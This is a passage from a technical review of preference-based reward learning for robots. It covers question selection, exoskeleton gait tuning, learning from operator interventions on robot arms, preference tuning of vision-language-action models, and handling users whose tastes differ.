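Bıyık and colleagues' user studies compared two ways of choosing questions but tested neither against random pairs. Bıyık presents active querying as the remedy for how little each comparison reveals, and *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard way to do it. Early simulations by Wilson and colleagues and by Sadigh and colleagues support active querying, since choosing questions deliberately reduced the number needed in both.

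Hejna and Sadigh, however, found that choosing pairs by disagreement beat random choice on only some of their simulated tasks. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks it made learning worse than random choice did.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared random questions with ordinary information gain on a Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, with a box standing in for a cat. The program began with demonstrations that had neglected one feature, such as the distance to the cat. After 10 simulated answers, the arm carried out the runs that scored best under the learned reward. When the neglected feature was the distance to the cat or the stove, both methods left the arm passing too close to that object. When it was the direction of the blade, both kept the blade pointed away from the cat. The researchers judged these runs by eye, and the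 way of choosing questions made little visible difference on this robot.

The merging car example may help explain why results vary. If a passenger never makes a mistake and could prefer any speed from 20 to 30 mph, the best first question yields 1 bit of information. A question made of two random speeds yields 0.87 bits on average, so choosing carefully gains very little. Once earlier answers have narrowed the range to between 24 and 25 mph, a question is useful only if the midpoint of its two speeds falls inside that range, which happens with just 18% of random pairs. A chosen pair such as 21.5 and 27.5 mph still splits the range in half and is easy to judge.

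Active querying should therefore matter most late in the process, or when useful comparisons are rare. Human error would increase its advantage at the start too, because some random pairs are too close to judge. But the experiments by Hejna and Sadigh, by Christiano and colleagues and by Merker and colleagues all used simulated answers, so they didn't penalise a method for asking questions that people can't answer. An engineer should choose questions by information gain where the calculation is quick, but shouldn't expect to need far fewer answers without trying random questions on the same task.

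### Better candidates, clearer questions and visible progress

A program can use information gain only to choose among runs that have already been generated. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates better runs to compare. Its program draws several different weight vectors from its belief and computes the best run for each. Each run shows what the robot would do if that guess at the weights were right, so a person's choice between two runs helps the program tell which guess is better. The program also looks for a scene that makes the difference clearer, for example by moving objects around a simulated table or changing grass to gravel on a delivery route.

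In a user study, 25 people answered six questions per task about simulated robots. The researchers told them what to value, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, and measured how well the learned rewards correlated with a reward that encoded those instructions. The table gives median results for CRED and two alternatives.

| Method | Correlation, table task | Correlation, delivery task | Ease of choosing, out of 7 |
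|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random runs in random scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Runs from the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead was significant except in the comparison with random runs on the table task. The program generated those runs at random but still used information gain to pick which pairs to show, so the study tests the effect of better candidates and scenes, not active querying against random querying. With simulated answers, random runs in random scenes had done well on the delivery task, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered more varied terrain, but people found these wandering routes harder to interpret.

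Merker and colleagues adjust the program's estimates of the feature weights before the first question. They sort the features into those learned well from the demonstrations, those the person neglected and those a language model labels irrelevant. The program keeps its estimates for the well-learned features, erases them for the neglected ones and pulls the irrelevant weights towards zero. Choosing questions by information gain then produces mostly questions about the neglected features. Over 20 simulated settings, the resulting rewards scored 13.0% better after five questions and 11.3% better after ten than those learned with ordinary information gain.

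The program can also tell the person which feature it needs to learn. Twelve people compared runs of a simulated arm carrying coffee, answering 10 questions for each of two tasks. In some conditions, they read a sentence above the questions with the information that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, or to the person, and a request to focus on that distance. The corrected belief and the sentence each improved the learned reward, and the two together worked best. The sentence also made choosing easier (p = 0.002). With the ordinary belief, the sentence lowered the average workload from 24.7 to 17.6 on a 100-point scale.

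The researchers obtained these gains under favourable conditions. They gave the program the correct neglected feature, and a simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed starting data. Naming one feature can also hide trade-offs, since someone who thinks only about the laptop doesn't reveal how much extra height above the table they would accept to stay clear of it. In simulations with a single neglected feature, rewards learned from such answers improved at first and then got worse. Some participants noticed the problem too, and one wasn't sure how far to prioritise the named feature over the others. It makes sense to name the feature for the first few questions and then ask people to judge the whole run, although Merker and colleagues did not test when to switch.

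Questions chosen for information gain can also discourage the person answering them. Information gain favours runs that score equally under the program's current estimate of what the person wants, so that the answer breaks the tie. As the estimate improves, these runs differ in ways that hardly affect their scores, and none of them has to be good. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that the person then sees little progress even though the program is learning.

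Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidate runs from a region around those the person has ranked highly. It groups the candidates into clusters and shows the person the run at the centre of each, so the options differ clearly. After each ranking, the region moves towards the person's favourites.

Fourteen people tried three methods on two physical robots, a JACO arm handing over objects and a small social robot called Blossom making gestures. They ranked three runs at a time, then ranked the methods themselves, with 2 points for the best and 0 for the worst. CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48 points and pure information gain averaged 0.63. The method that searched around favourites without separating the options averaged 0.89. People found CMA-ES-IG's questions easier than that method's, but not significantly easier than those from information gain. They seem to have disliked information gain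 for its lack of improvement.

In simulations with 4 or 8 features, information gain recovered the weights better than CMA-ES-IG, the most popular method, but it did worse with 16 or 32. For a short session with a few named features, an engineer could use information gain and show the current best run from time to time. Dennler and colleagues gave participants a button to see that run.

### Setting up a session

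Clips should be long enough to contain the event that matters. One or two seconds suited Christiano and colleagues' locomotion tasks, but a handover only makes sense from start to finish. Dennler and colleagues showed the whole handover in 9 seconds, and their gestures lasted 5 seconds. Whole runs suit weighted features, which describe a trajectory as a unit, whereas a network that scores single steps learns more easily from shorter clips. Longer clips also limit how many comparisons a person can judge. If two 9-second runs are shown in sequence, 15 questions take four and a half minutes of viewing, plus the time needed to answer.

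Both runs should appear from the same camera position, and the view has to show the features being compared. Merker and colleagues measured the distance to the stove from the centre of the cooktop, so an arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still count as fairly far away. A person would object to that run, but the measured distance would do little to explain the objection. Before collecting answers, an engineer can look at a few pairs that differ in only one feature and check that the difference is visible.

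Merker and colleagues showed the runs in simulation because an arbitrary motion could be dangerous on a real arm. A safety filter would remove that danger, but it would also remove the bad runs that people need to see and reject. Their interface played the two runs side by side and had a replay button. After a pilot study, Dennler and colleagues added a box for saving a favourite run because people wanted to refer back to something they had seen.

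The interface should offer "about equal" and "skip" as separate answers. An "about equal" from someone who understood both runs is useful information about the reward, but the program should drop pairs that people skip because they couldn't see what happened. Many skips are a sign that the clips are too short, the view is poor, or the selection rule favors pairs whose differences aren't visible.

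Waiting for questions tires people, as does answering them. DemPref's slow search for questions caused 45-second waits. Bıyık and colleagues avoided that search by preparing 500,000 pairs in advance and scoring those. In Dennler and colleagues' tests, choosing a question by information gain took 0.4 seconds with 4 features and 6.3 seconds with 32.

None of these user studies varied session length, so none measured a limit on how many questions a person can answer well. Bıyık and colleagues asked 30 questions per task, and Merker and colleagues had each participant answer 80 across all conditions. A reasonable plan is a short practice round, as Cao and colleagues gave their volunteers, then about 30 questions and a break. Hejna and Sadigh found that learning suffered when fewer than 75% of a user's answers were correct, so 30 careful answers may well be more useful than 60 from someone who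 has stopped paying attention.

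## Training in simulation or on the physical robot

Merk and colleagues trained their drone's policy in simulation and then flew it, and Hejna and Sadigh transferred policies from simulation to a Franka arm. Mistakes made in simulation do no physical harm, but someone has to build a simulator that resembles the robot. The Pupper robot dog's controller had learned many ways of walking before any user gave a ranking, so the rankings were needed only to select one of them.

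The program can also learn on the physical robot. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues had people walk in a motorised exoskeleton and used each preference they gave to choose the next gait. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on a robot arm while an operator stood ready to take over.

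| Route | Example of the time needed | Physical risk | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train in simulation, then transfer | 4 hours 43 minutes to label and train the drone's loop | Mostly in the first real runs | A simulator that matches the robot, and a graphics processor |
| Select from a policy trained for many behaviours | About 20 minutes per Pupper user, after the policy's training | Low within the range already tested | A simulator and an adjustable controller |
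| Optimise on the device between answers | One hour of walking and one of setup per exoskeleton wearer | A person is inside or beside the machine | The device and a library of stable behaviours |
| Run reinforcement learning on the robot | 21 to 122 minutes per task on Liu and colleagues' arm | Highest, because untested actions reach the hardware | A robot, cameras, a steering device, graphics processors and an operator |

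### Tuning an exoskeleton while someone wears it

Atalante, an exoskeleton made by Wandercraft, moves its wearer's legs with 12 motorised joints. Only the wearer can feel whether a gait is comfortable. Engineers often measure energy use instead, but in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) couldn't infer wearers' preferences from it, because Atalante doesn't require them to put any effort into walking.

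The CoSpar algorithm first tuned only step length, with 15 values from 8 to 18 centimetres. An optimiser had already computed a stable gait for each value, and CoSpar could choose only from these gaits. After each walk, the wearer compared the gait with the previous one, since people had trouble remembering more than two. The wearer could also ask for longer or shorter steps.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits. They then walked in the gaits that CoSpar rated best, average and worst, in random order, and ranked them without knowing the ratings. All three people's rankings matched CoSpar's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. But the three gaits had very different ratings, so the test shows that CoSpar found the right region, not that it found the ideal step length to the centimetre.

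The 2020 study tuned six settings: step length, duration, width and height, and two angles of the pelvis. With ten values each, these would make a million gaits. CoSpar updates its estimate of every gait after each answer, which would require a table of a trillion numbers. The new algorithm, LineCoSpar, looks at only a few gaits at a time:

1. The program draws a random line through the gait it currently rates best and picks evenly spaced gaits along it.
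2. It adds the gaits that the wearer has already tried or suggested. With ten gaits on the line, this makes at most 68 candidates in the 30th round.
3. It draws one possible scoring function at random from its current belief, and selects the candidate that scores highest.
4. The wearer walks in that gait, then compares it with the previous one or reports no preference.
5. The wearer can suggest a change, such as shorter steps. The program records this as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just walked.
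6. The program updates its belief and starts again.

The belief is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over scoring functions in which similar gaits tend to get similar scores. The program therefore also learns something about 13-centimetre steps from an answer about 12-centimetre steps. It updates the belief by applying the Bradley-Terry model to whole gaits, with an extra setting for how noisy the answers are.

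Drawing a scoring function at random, known as *Thompson sampling*, makes the program return to comfortable gaits but still try uncertain ones. Suppose it scores short steps at 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and long steps at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two scores vary independently, long steps score higher in 35% of draws. If further walks reduce the standard deviation for long steps to 0.1, with the mean unchanged, that share falls to 8%. Choosing by information gain would instead favour the most informative gaits, even if they were unpleasant to walk in.

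Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits, making at most 29 comparisons. Tucker and colleagues then had each volunteer compare the program's best gait with four random ones, without telling them the learning phase was over. The volunteers preferred the program's gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four chose it every time, one chose it three times, and one chose it only once.

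A result of 20 out of 24 is very unlikely to be luck, but a random gait is easy to beat, and the test didn't include the exoskeleton's usual gait. The result also didn't come from comparisons alone, because each wearer could make up to 30 suggestions, and such suggestions made learning faster in simulation.

The study also gives a reason to tune each device to its wearer. A formula that favours letting the body fall forward into each step predicted all of one wearer's choices but only 12.5% of another's. The opposite formula, which favours keeping the body's weight over the feet, predicted all of the second wearer's choices.

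Later work extended the method. *ROIAL* (2020) estimates how a wearer would rate the whole range of acceptable gaits, instead of only finding the best. It also tries to avoid asking about undesirable gaits, which form a "region of avoidance". Three able-bodied people tested it on Atalante with four gait settings. *POLAR* (2022) reports that researchers used preference learning to tune a two-legged robot, AMBER-3M, and a powered artificial leg, AMPRO3. In 2026, *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues) and *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* both used preferences to adjust how an exoskeleton assists its wearer.

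Tuning on body signals makes more sense when the goal is to save the wearer effort. *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement* cites a reduction of up to 37.9% in energy use with an ankle exoskeleton. But this kind of tuning can take several hours of continuous walking. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider that impractical for many disabled people, and their method in *Reducing the muscle activity of walking using a portable hip exoskeleton* cuts the measurement in each round from about 120 seconds to 25.

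An hour of comparisons is more manageable, but the evidence from Atalante comes entirely from able-bodied people. Tucker and colleagues expected people with paraplegia to have different preferences but had not yet tested the method with them.

### Learning on an arm from interventions

Atalante's program could choose only gaits that an optimiser had already made stable, but an arm learning a new task by reinforcement learning will try movements that nobody has checked. An operator can make this safer by taking over when the arm is about to do something wrong. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats these interventions as evidence of what the operator prefers.

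The robot is a Franka arm with three cameras, and the operator steers it with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. An image classifier gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The classifier therefore defines the goal, and the operator's feedback guides the policy toward it. Training starts with a few successful demonstrations and some nearly random movements.

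When the operator takes over, the program stores the state $s$, the operator's action $a_p$, and the action $a_w$ that the policy had proposed. The arm carries out only the operator's action.

Such a pair differs from the answer to a comparison, where the program chooses two finished runs and the person sees how both turned out. In an intervention, the operator chooses when to step in and supplies one of the actions, and nobody finds out where the other would have led. The pair therefore records what the operator expected to go wrong, and that expectation may be mistaken. In the pair, the fault also falls on a single action, although the trouble may have started several steps earlier.

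A correction gives more information than a choice between two options because it includes the direction and size of a movement, and it can prevent a collision. But it requires a person who can steer the arm and watch it throughout training. Someone who can do neither could still compare recordings afterwards.

### The preference gate

Copying every correction would limit the policy to the operator's skill. OHP-RL therefore learns a *preference gate*, $\beta(s)$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly past interventions guide the policy in each state. The gate relies on a *critic*, a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates how much reward the robot will earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

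For each stored intervention, the program samples a new action $\tilde a$ from the current policy. It then trains the gate towards

$$\beta_{\text{target}}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[Q(s,a_p) - Q(s,\tilde a)]\right)}$$

In states from the robot's ordinary operation, it trains the gate towards 0, so that guidance doesn't spread to places where nobody intervened.

Suppose the gripper is approaching a bell from the side and will tip it over. The critic gives the operator's correction a value of 0.8 and the policy's action 0.1, so the target is 0.67. Once the policy has learned an equally good action, the target drops to 0.5. Since success earns a reward of 1, most values should lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the formula reduces guidance but never removes it entirely.

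The gate multiplies a second loss, which the program adds to the usual reinforcement learning loss for the policy:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \beta(s)\left(\lVert \tilde a - a_p \rVert - \lVert \tilde a - a_w \rVert\right)$$

This loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. For example, if movements are along one axis, with the rejected action at 0 and the operator's at 2 cm to the right, the expression in brackets is 0 for a movement of 1 cm and −2 for a movement of either 2 cm or 3 cm. The policy can therefore go further than the operator without penalty, whereas an imitation loss would penalise any departure from 2 cm. The task reward can determine whether the policy should go further.

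### Three tasks on the Franka arm

The tasks all depend on contact that is hard to predict. The arm has to press the bell from above. How a pushed ball moves depends on friction and on where the gripper touches it. A sand bag changes shape as the arm grasps and carries it. The table compares success rates after training, with no operator involved.

| Method | Use of interventions | Press bell | Push ball | Move sand bag |
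|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | Gated preferences, with the task reward | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SILRI | Partial imitation, with the task reward | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP* | Preferences that train the critic, with the task reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | Extra experience for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | Imitation only | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | Values learned from interventions, without the task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |

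OHP-RL clearly outperformed the other methods only on the ball task. Three methods reached 100% on the bell, and SILRI nearly tied OHP-RL on the sand bag. The success rates are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with 50 attempts per task, so 68% and 66% may differ by a single success. PVP* is Mo and colleagues' modification of an earlier method, so its scores don't show how well the original would perform.

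Fixing the gate at 0.5 cut success on the bell from 100% to 76%, even though the learned gate also averaged about 0.5. The gate's value therefore has to vary between states. The learned gate was highest close to the bell, where a sideways approach is most dangerous. Without the task reward, success fell to 34%, so the operator's preferences alone weren't enough to teach the task.

OHP-RL's performance also dropped less when corrections were rough. When the researchers limited interventions on the sand bag task to moving the arm to safety, not towards the goal, success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SILRI. This is good evidence for treating interventions as preferences, because operators in a hurry may do little more than move the arm to safety.

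### Successes that contain mistakes

When an operator corrects a robot that is heading the wrong way and the attempt then succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning gives some of the credit for the success to the actions that made the correction necessary. Liu and colleagues designed PACT, a preference-calibrated method, to remove that credit.

PACT first learns to estimate progress from 20 demonstrations, which it assumes advance steadily from 0 to 1. When estimated progress drops shortly before a rescue, the program marks those steps as a mistake. It then checks whether the critic rates the policy's action $a^\pi$ above the operator's action $a^h$ at the moment of takeover:

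$$A = \max\left(Q(s,a^\pi) - Q(s,a^h),\ 0\right)$$

If the values are 0.6 and 0.5, $A$ is 0.1. The program lowers the critic's training target by 0.1 for the last step of the mistake but by only 0.005 for the first, because early actions are less likely to have caused it. A separate loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from its own.

Liu and colleagues tested PACT on a six-jointed Galaxea A1X arm. The five tasks included pressing down a toaster handle, fitting a block into a hole and moving a part between pegs. PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and training took 63 minutes per task instead of 81. Success improved most on the peg task, from 10% to 62.5%.

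The operator controlled the robot for 32% of training steps with PACT and 47% with HIL-SERL. That is about 24 minutes of steering per task for PACT and 40 for HIL-SERL, calculated by multiplying each task's share by its training time. A person working at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors could answer 290 to 480 comparisons in 24 minutes. The operator also has to watch the robot for the rest of training.

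PACT didn't make the critic's estimates more accurate by Liu and colleagues' measure. During mistakes, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the later reward by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. Some underestimation makes sense because the reward came only after a person stepped in, which won't happen when the policy runs on its own.

Nobody has compared PACT with OHP-RL on the same tasks. Both assume that the operator's action is better than the one it replaces, which may not hold on more complicated robots. *ROVE* (2026) treats interventions on humanoid robots as mixed in quality, because the operator's posture may not match the robot's at takeover and the operator needs time to adapt.

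### Vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Developers usually train one to imitate demonstrations, then adapt it to a particular robot and set of tasks. Preference tuning can teach it to distinguish good attempts from bad ones without a separate reward model.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, tuned OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters. The model attempts each task many times, and a program scores the attempts and pairs the best with the worst. Write $\pi(\zeta)$ for the probability that the model produces attempt $\zeta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)$ for its probability before tuning. For a better attempt $\zeta_w$ and a worse one $\zeta_l$, the loss is

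$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\zeta_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(\zeta_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $\beta$ is a fixed scale, unrelated to OHP-RL's gate. Suppose tuning has made the better attempt four times as likely as before and the worse one half as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the predicted chance of preferring the better attempt is 8/9, or 89%. The change in an attempt's probability takes the place of its reward in the Bradley-Terry model.

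GRAPE derives its preferences from automatic scores rather than human judgments. A vision-language model divides each task into stages, and a language model writes formulas for the penalties in each stage, such as a penalty for collisions. An attempt's score combines these penalties with whether it succeeded and the probability the robot's policy assigned to its actions. Zhang and colleagues chose automatic scores because human ranking would take expertise and a lot of time.

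Across 30 tasks on a physical robot, the tuned model succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, compared with 32.3% for the model trained only by imitation. A version tuned for safety reduced the collision rate on the physical robot from 53% to 30%, which is still high enough that the robot needs other protection. The paper's headline 37% reduction in collisions is the average of a 44% reduction on the physical robot and a 31% reduction in simulation.

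GRAPE's pairs have to begin from the same starting state. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, consider this infeasible in the real world, where a robot can't undo its actions. Their method, HAPO, gets its preferences from people who take over to correct OpenVLA as it works. It labels the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the rest as desirable. Because each action has its own label, HAPO doesn't need a matching attempt from the same state.

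The fixed window of ten actions is simpler than PACT's search for the start of a mistake, but it can count good actions as mistakes. Xia and colleagues tested HAPO in simulation with 50 corrected attempts per task, and on a physical robot doing a precise packing task. Tuning used four A100 data-centre graphics processors, whereas OHP-RL ran on two ordinary 16-gigabyte ones.

Other VLA projects also differ in whether they use human or automatic feedback. *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes a method called RECAP, which learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by people steering the robot. The paper warns that such methods are hard to run at many sites at once because they occupy hardware and operators. *NORA-1.5* (2025) instead uses automatic preference rewards based partly on a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions).

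Hong and colleagues used style labels on demonstrations. When they adapted a VLA to a new task using demonstrations without these labels, it completed the task more often but followed the requested style less well. An engineer who adapts a tuned model to a new task should therefore check whether it still follows the old preferences.

None of these projects used human comparisons between two clips of the robot. GRAPE's loss could use human rankings instead of automatic scores, which would teach a VLA more directly how someone wants a task done.

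### Hazards on real hardware

**Unsafe exploration.** An operator may not stop a robot arm in time, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 15 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds the operator might take to react. Learned preferences can't guarantee safety either. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) separates methods that shape a robot's objective, including preference learning, from methods that enforce hard limits. Limits on speed, force and workspace therefore belong in the low-level controller, where the learned policy can't override them.

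**Resets.** If it takes 30 seconds to put the objects back, 100 attempts need 50 minutes of resetting. Small differences in the starting position can also distort people's comparisons. A poor policy may look good because the sand bag happened to land in an easy shape. The program should match the starting positions within each pair as closely as possible, and otherwise assign them to the policies at random. Exoskeleton tuning largely avoids the problem because the wearer can just start walking again.

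**State estimation.** A simulator provides the exact position of every object, but a physical robot has to estimate positions from its sensors. This probably explains why Hejna and Sadigh's Franka arm pushed its block less accurately on one side of the table. When learning happens on the robot, estimation errors can also affect the reward. Mo and colleagues found that success rates tended to be higher on tasks where success was easy to recognise from the robot's observations. Before training, an engineer should test the success classifier on near misses filmed with the robot's own cameras.

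**Judgements from simulated video.** A person may like a fast handover on a screen but flinch when a real arm does it. Simulated clips can also leave out motor noise, vibration and loose joints. Even adding simulated physics changed how well viewers recognised the humanoid's walking styles. The drone's policies worked in real flights, but this doesn't show that the annotator would have ranked the real loops in the same order as the simulated ones.

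Repeating about 20 of the simulated questions with clips from the real robot would show whether the person's answers differ greatly between the two. The person should also answer the simulated questions a second time, because some answers will change by chance. If 18 of the 20 answers stay the same when the simulated questions are repeated, but only 12 match the answers about the real clips, the engineer should collect new comparisons on the robot.

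## Handling users who differ and feedback richer than a choice

Most of the methods so far learn from one person or treat everyone's answers as one person's. But people's preferences can differ sharply, as they did among the exoskeleton wearers.

### When half the users want the opposite

Suppose a robot arm hands cups to 30 people and can move at three speeds. For 15 of them, a fast handover is worth 2 points, a medium one 1 and a slow one 0. The other 15 score the speeds in reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people in the first group choose fast over slow 88% of the time, and people in the second group do so 12% of the time. If everyone answers equally often, people choose fast in 50% of these comparisons overall. The other two pairs of speeds also split evenly, so the best-fitting single reward gives all three speeds the same score.

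The fitted reward then doesn't favour any speed, not even the medium one, which might be a tolerable compromise for everyone. Something incidental, such as a small penalty on motor effort, may determine the policy's speed.

Collecting more answers doesn't help. The loss stays at $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per comparison, the same as if people had answered at random. An engineer can distinguish differing tastes from random answers by asking each person the same question twice. People with the tastes above would repeat their answer about fast and slow 79% of the time, compared with 50% for people answering at random.

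An uneven split causes a different problem. If 21 people like fast handovers and nine like slow ones, fast handovers win 65% of their comparisons with slow ones. A policy trained on the fitted reward would hand over fast every time, and the nine would always get the speed they like least.

### One reward per person, or a mixture

Separating people's answers avoids this conflict but can leave little data for learning each reward. The table shows how the data would be divided if the 30 people each gave 50 answers.

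| Approach | Reward models | Answers available to each model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 1 | 1,500 |
| One reward per person | 30 | 50 |
| Mixture of three rewards | 3 | 1,500, weighted by how well the model explains each person |
| Three representative rewards | 3 | About 500, plus a weak influence from everyone else |

Fifty answers may be enough to set three weights on named features, but the drone's reward networks learned from 1,000. One way to need fewer answers is to avoid using comparisons to teach the basic task. In *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) start with a policy that can already do the task. They leave it unchanged and train a second network to adjust its actions. One part of the second network's loss keeps the adjusted actions close to the originals, and another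 favours actions that score well under the user's own reward model.

Wang and colleagues report that their method personalises behaviour more than earlier methods and harms task performance less, in simulated assistive tasks and in a real-world study with eight people. Each user still has to answer enough comparisons to train a reward model.

Separate policies also take a lot of work to check. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use. US rules for these devices require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden if every wearer had a different learned policy.

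A *mixture* assumes that there are a few types of user, each with its own reward. Write $\mathcal{L}_{ik}$ for the probability of all of user $i$'s answers under reward $k$, and $\rho_k$ for the share of users expected to be of that type. The probability that user $i$ is of type $k$ is then

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k \mathcal{L}_{ik}}{\sum_{k'} \rho_{k'} \mathcal{L}_{ik'}}$$

Suppose the fast and slow types are equally common, and a new user chooses fast over slow in three out of four comparisons. The formula gives a 98% chance that this user is of the fast type. Four answers are enough because the program has already learned from earlier users what each type prefers. During training, each user's answers affect each type's reward in proportion to the probability that the user is of that type.

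The program has to know which answers came from the same person. If 1,500 strangers each answered one handover question, the answers would split evenly for every pair of speeds, and no calculation could distinguish two opposed groups from people answering at random.

### A few representative rewards

Kim and colleagues assign each user to one group and learn one reward per group. Their method, Preference-based Reward Clustering (PREC), works like this:

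1. A shared network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It learns from everyone's clips but uses none of their labels, so mistakes in the labels can't affect it. The program then freezes this network.
2. The engineer chooses the number of groups, and the program adds a small reward model for each one on top of the shared network.
3. The program assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.
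4. It retrains each reward model, counting the labels from its own group at full weight and everyone else's at 5%.
5. After eight rounds of steps 3 and 4, it trains one policy per group from stored robot data.

The 5% weight, which Kim and colleagues call a *leak*, keeps a small group's reward from fitting a handful of labels too closely. If all 30 users give equally many labels, outsiders supply 9% of the training weight in a group of ten and 41% in a group of two. The leak therefore pulls a small minority's reward towards the majority's taste, but in the experiments it raised the average scores of the least satisfied users. Kim and colleagues also prove that no round can worsen the objective the method optimises, provided the expected group sizes stay fixed, though the final grouping may not be the best one.

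Each of 30 scripted users labeled single clips of a simulated walking or running robot as good or bad, rather than comparing clips. Each user's preferences were a set of weights on three features, such as energy use, posture and regularity of gait, and the script labeled a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Users gave 50 or 100 labels each, depending on the robot.

With two groups, PREC separated the users' tastes about as well as the best baseline, scoring 0.64 against 0.62 on a measure where 1 means tight, well-separated groups. With five groups, it scored 0.54 against 0.27, even though that baseline had access to the true features and PREC did not.

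Kim and colleagues compared the resulting policies with those from five other approaches: one pooled reward, a pooled reward designed for inconsistent labels, a separate reward for each user, and two methods that summarise each user as a short list of numbers. With error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups gave the best results on all four robots for the average user, for the worst-off 30%, and on a geometric mean that penalises inequality. The advantage largely persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

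Beating the baselines didn't always satisfy users. Their mean score, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups, was 0.80 on a running robot called HalfCheetah but only 0.47 on the four-legged Ant. For the worst-off 30% of users on Ant, it was 0.17, so most of the clips were bad by their own standard. One result for a reduced version of PREC on Ant has a geometric mean above the ordinary mean, which is mathematically impossible, so small differences on that robot deserve little weight.

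Kim and colleagues used no real people and no physical robot, and leave both to future work. Their scripted users all used 0.5 as the threshold between good and bad, but real users' thresholds would vary. A strict person and a lenient one with the same taste would label many clips differently, and PREC might put them in separate groups. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't depend on a person's threshold.

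### Telling the robot what to change

Learning from comparisons assumes little more than that people tend to choose the run they like better. Richer feedback can teach the robot more per answer, but it requires further assumptions about how people express themselves, and the program may misinterpret the feedback if any of them is wrong.

*Comparative language feedback* is a phrase that says how a run should change, such as "slower near the cup". Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, learn what such phrases mean before any user gives a preference. Each training example contains two runs, A and B, and a phrase describing how B differs from A. One network turns each run into a list of numbers, $\phi$, and a language model called T5 turns the phrase into a list of the same length, $\psi$. Training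 minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve. Runs become points in a shared space, and a phrase becomes a direction in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the space has only two numbers, speed and distance from the cup. If run A is at (0.6, 0.2), run B is at (0.2, 0.2) and "slower" is (−1, 0), the product is 0.4. Swapping the runs gives −0.4 and a higher loss, because A is not slower than B.

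When a user watches a run and says "slower", the program adds the phrase's numbers to the run's to get an imagined, improved run. It then learns two kinds of preference through the Bradley-Terry model:

- The improved run is better than the original.
- The improved run is better than the one that a different phrase, such as "farther from the cup", would have produced.

The second kind assumes that people mention the change they care about most. In simulation, learning from both kinds worked better than learning from either alone. But the simulated users tended to mention changes that mattered to them, whereas a real person may mention whatever is easiest to name or happened last in the run. A phrase also doesn't specify how much slower the robot should go, so the program has to infer this from reactions to other runs.

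The program chooses queries by information gain, as it does for comparisons, but it shows a single run and predicts the phrase the person will use in response. It assumes that people tend to use phrases that point from the run they saw towards their ideal one. Suppose the person's ideal speed is either 0.2 or 0.6 metres per second. After a run at 0.8, the person would say "slower" in both cases, so the program would learn nothing. After a run at 0.4, the person would say "slower" if the ideal is 0.2 and "faster" if it is 0.6, so a correct answer would identify the ideal speed.

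### Phrases against comparisons on a real arm

Hirota and colleagues tested the method on a physical WidowX arm that had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without hitting a pan. They trained the shared space on runs and phrases that varied in speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. If each of these could go up or down, a phrase would indicate one of six possibilities and carry at most 2.6 bits of information, compared with one bit for a comparison.

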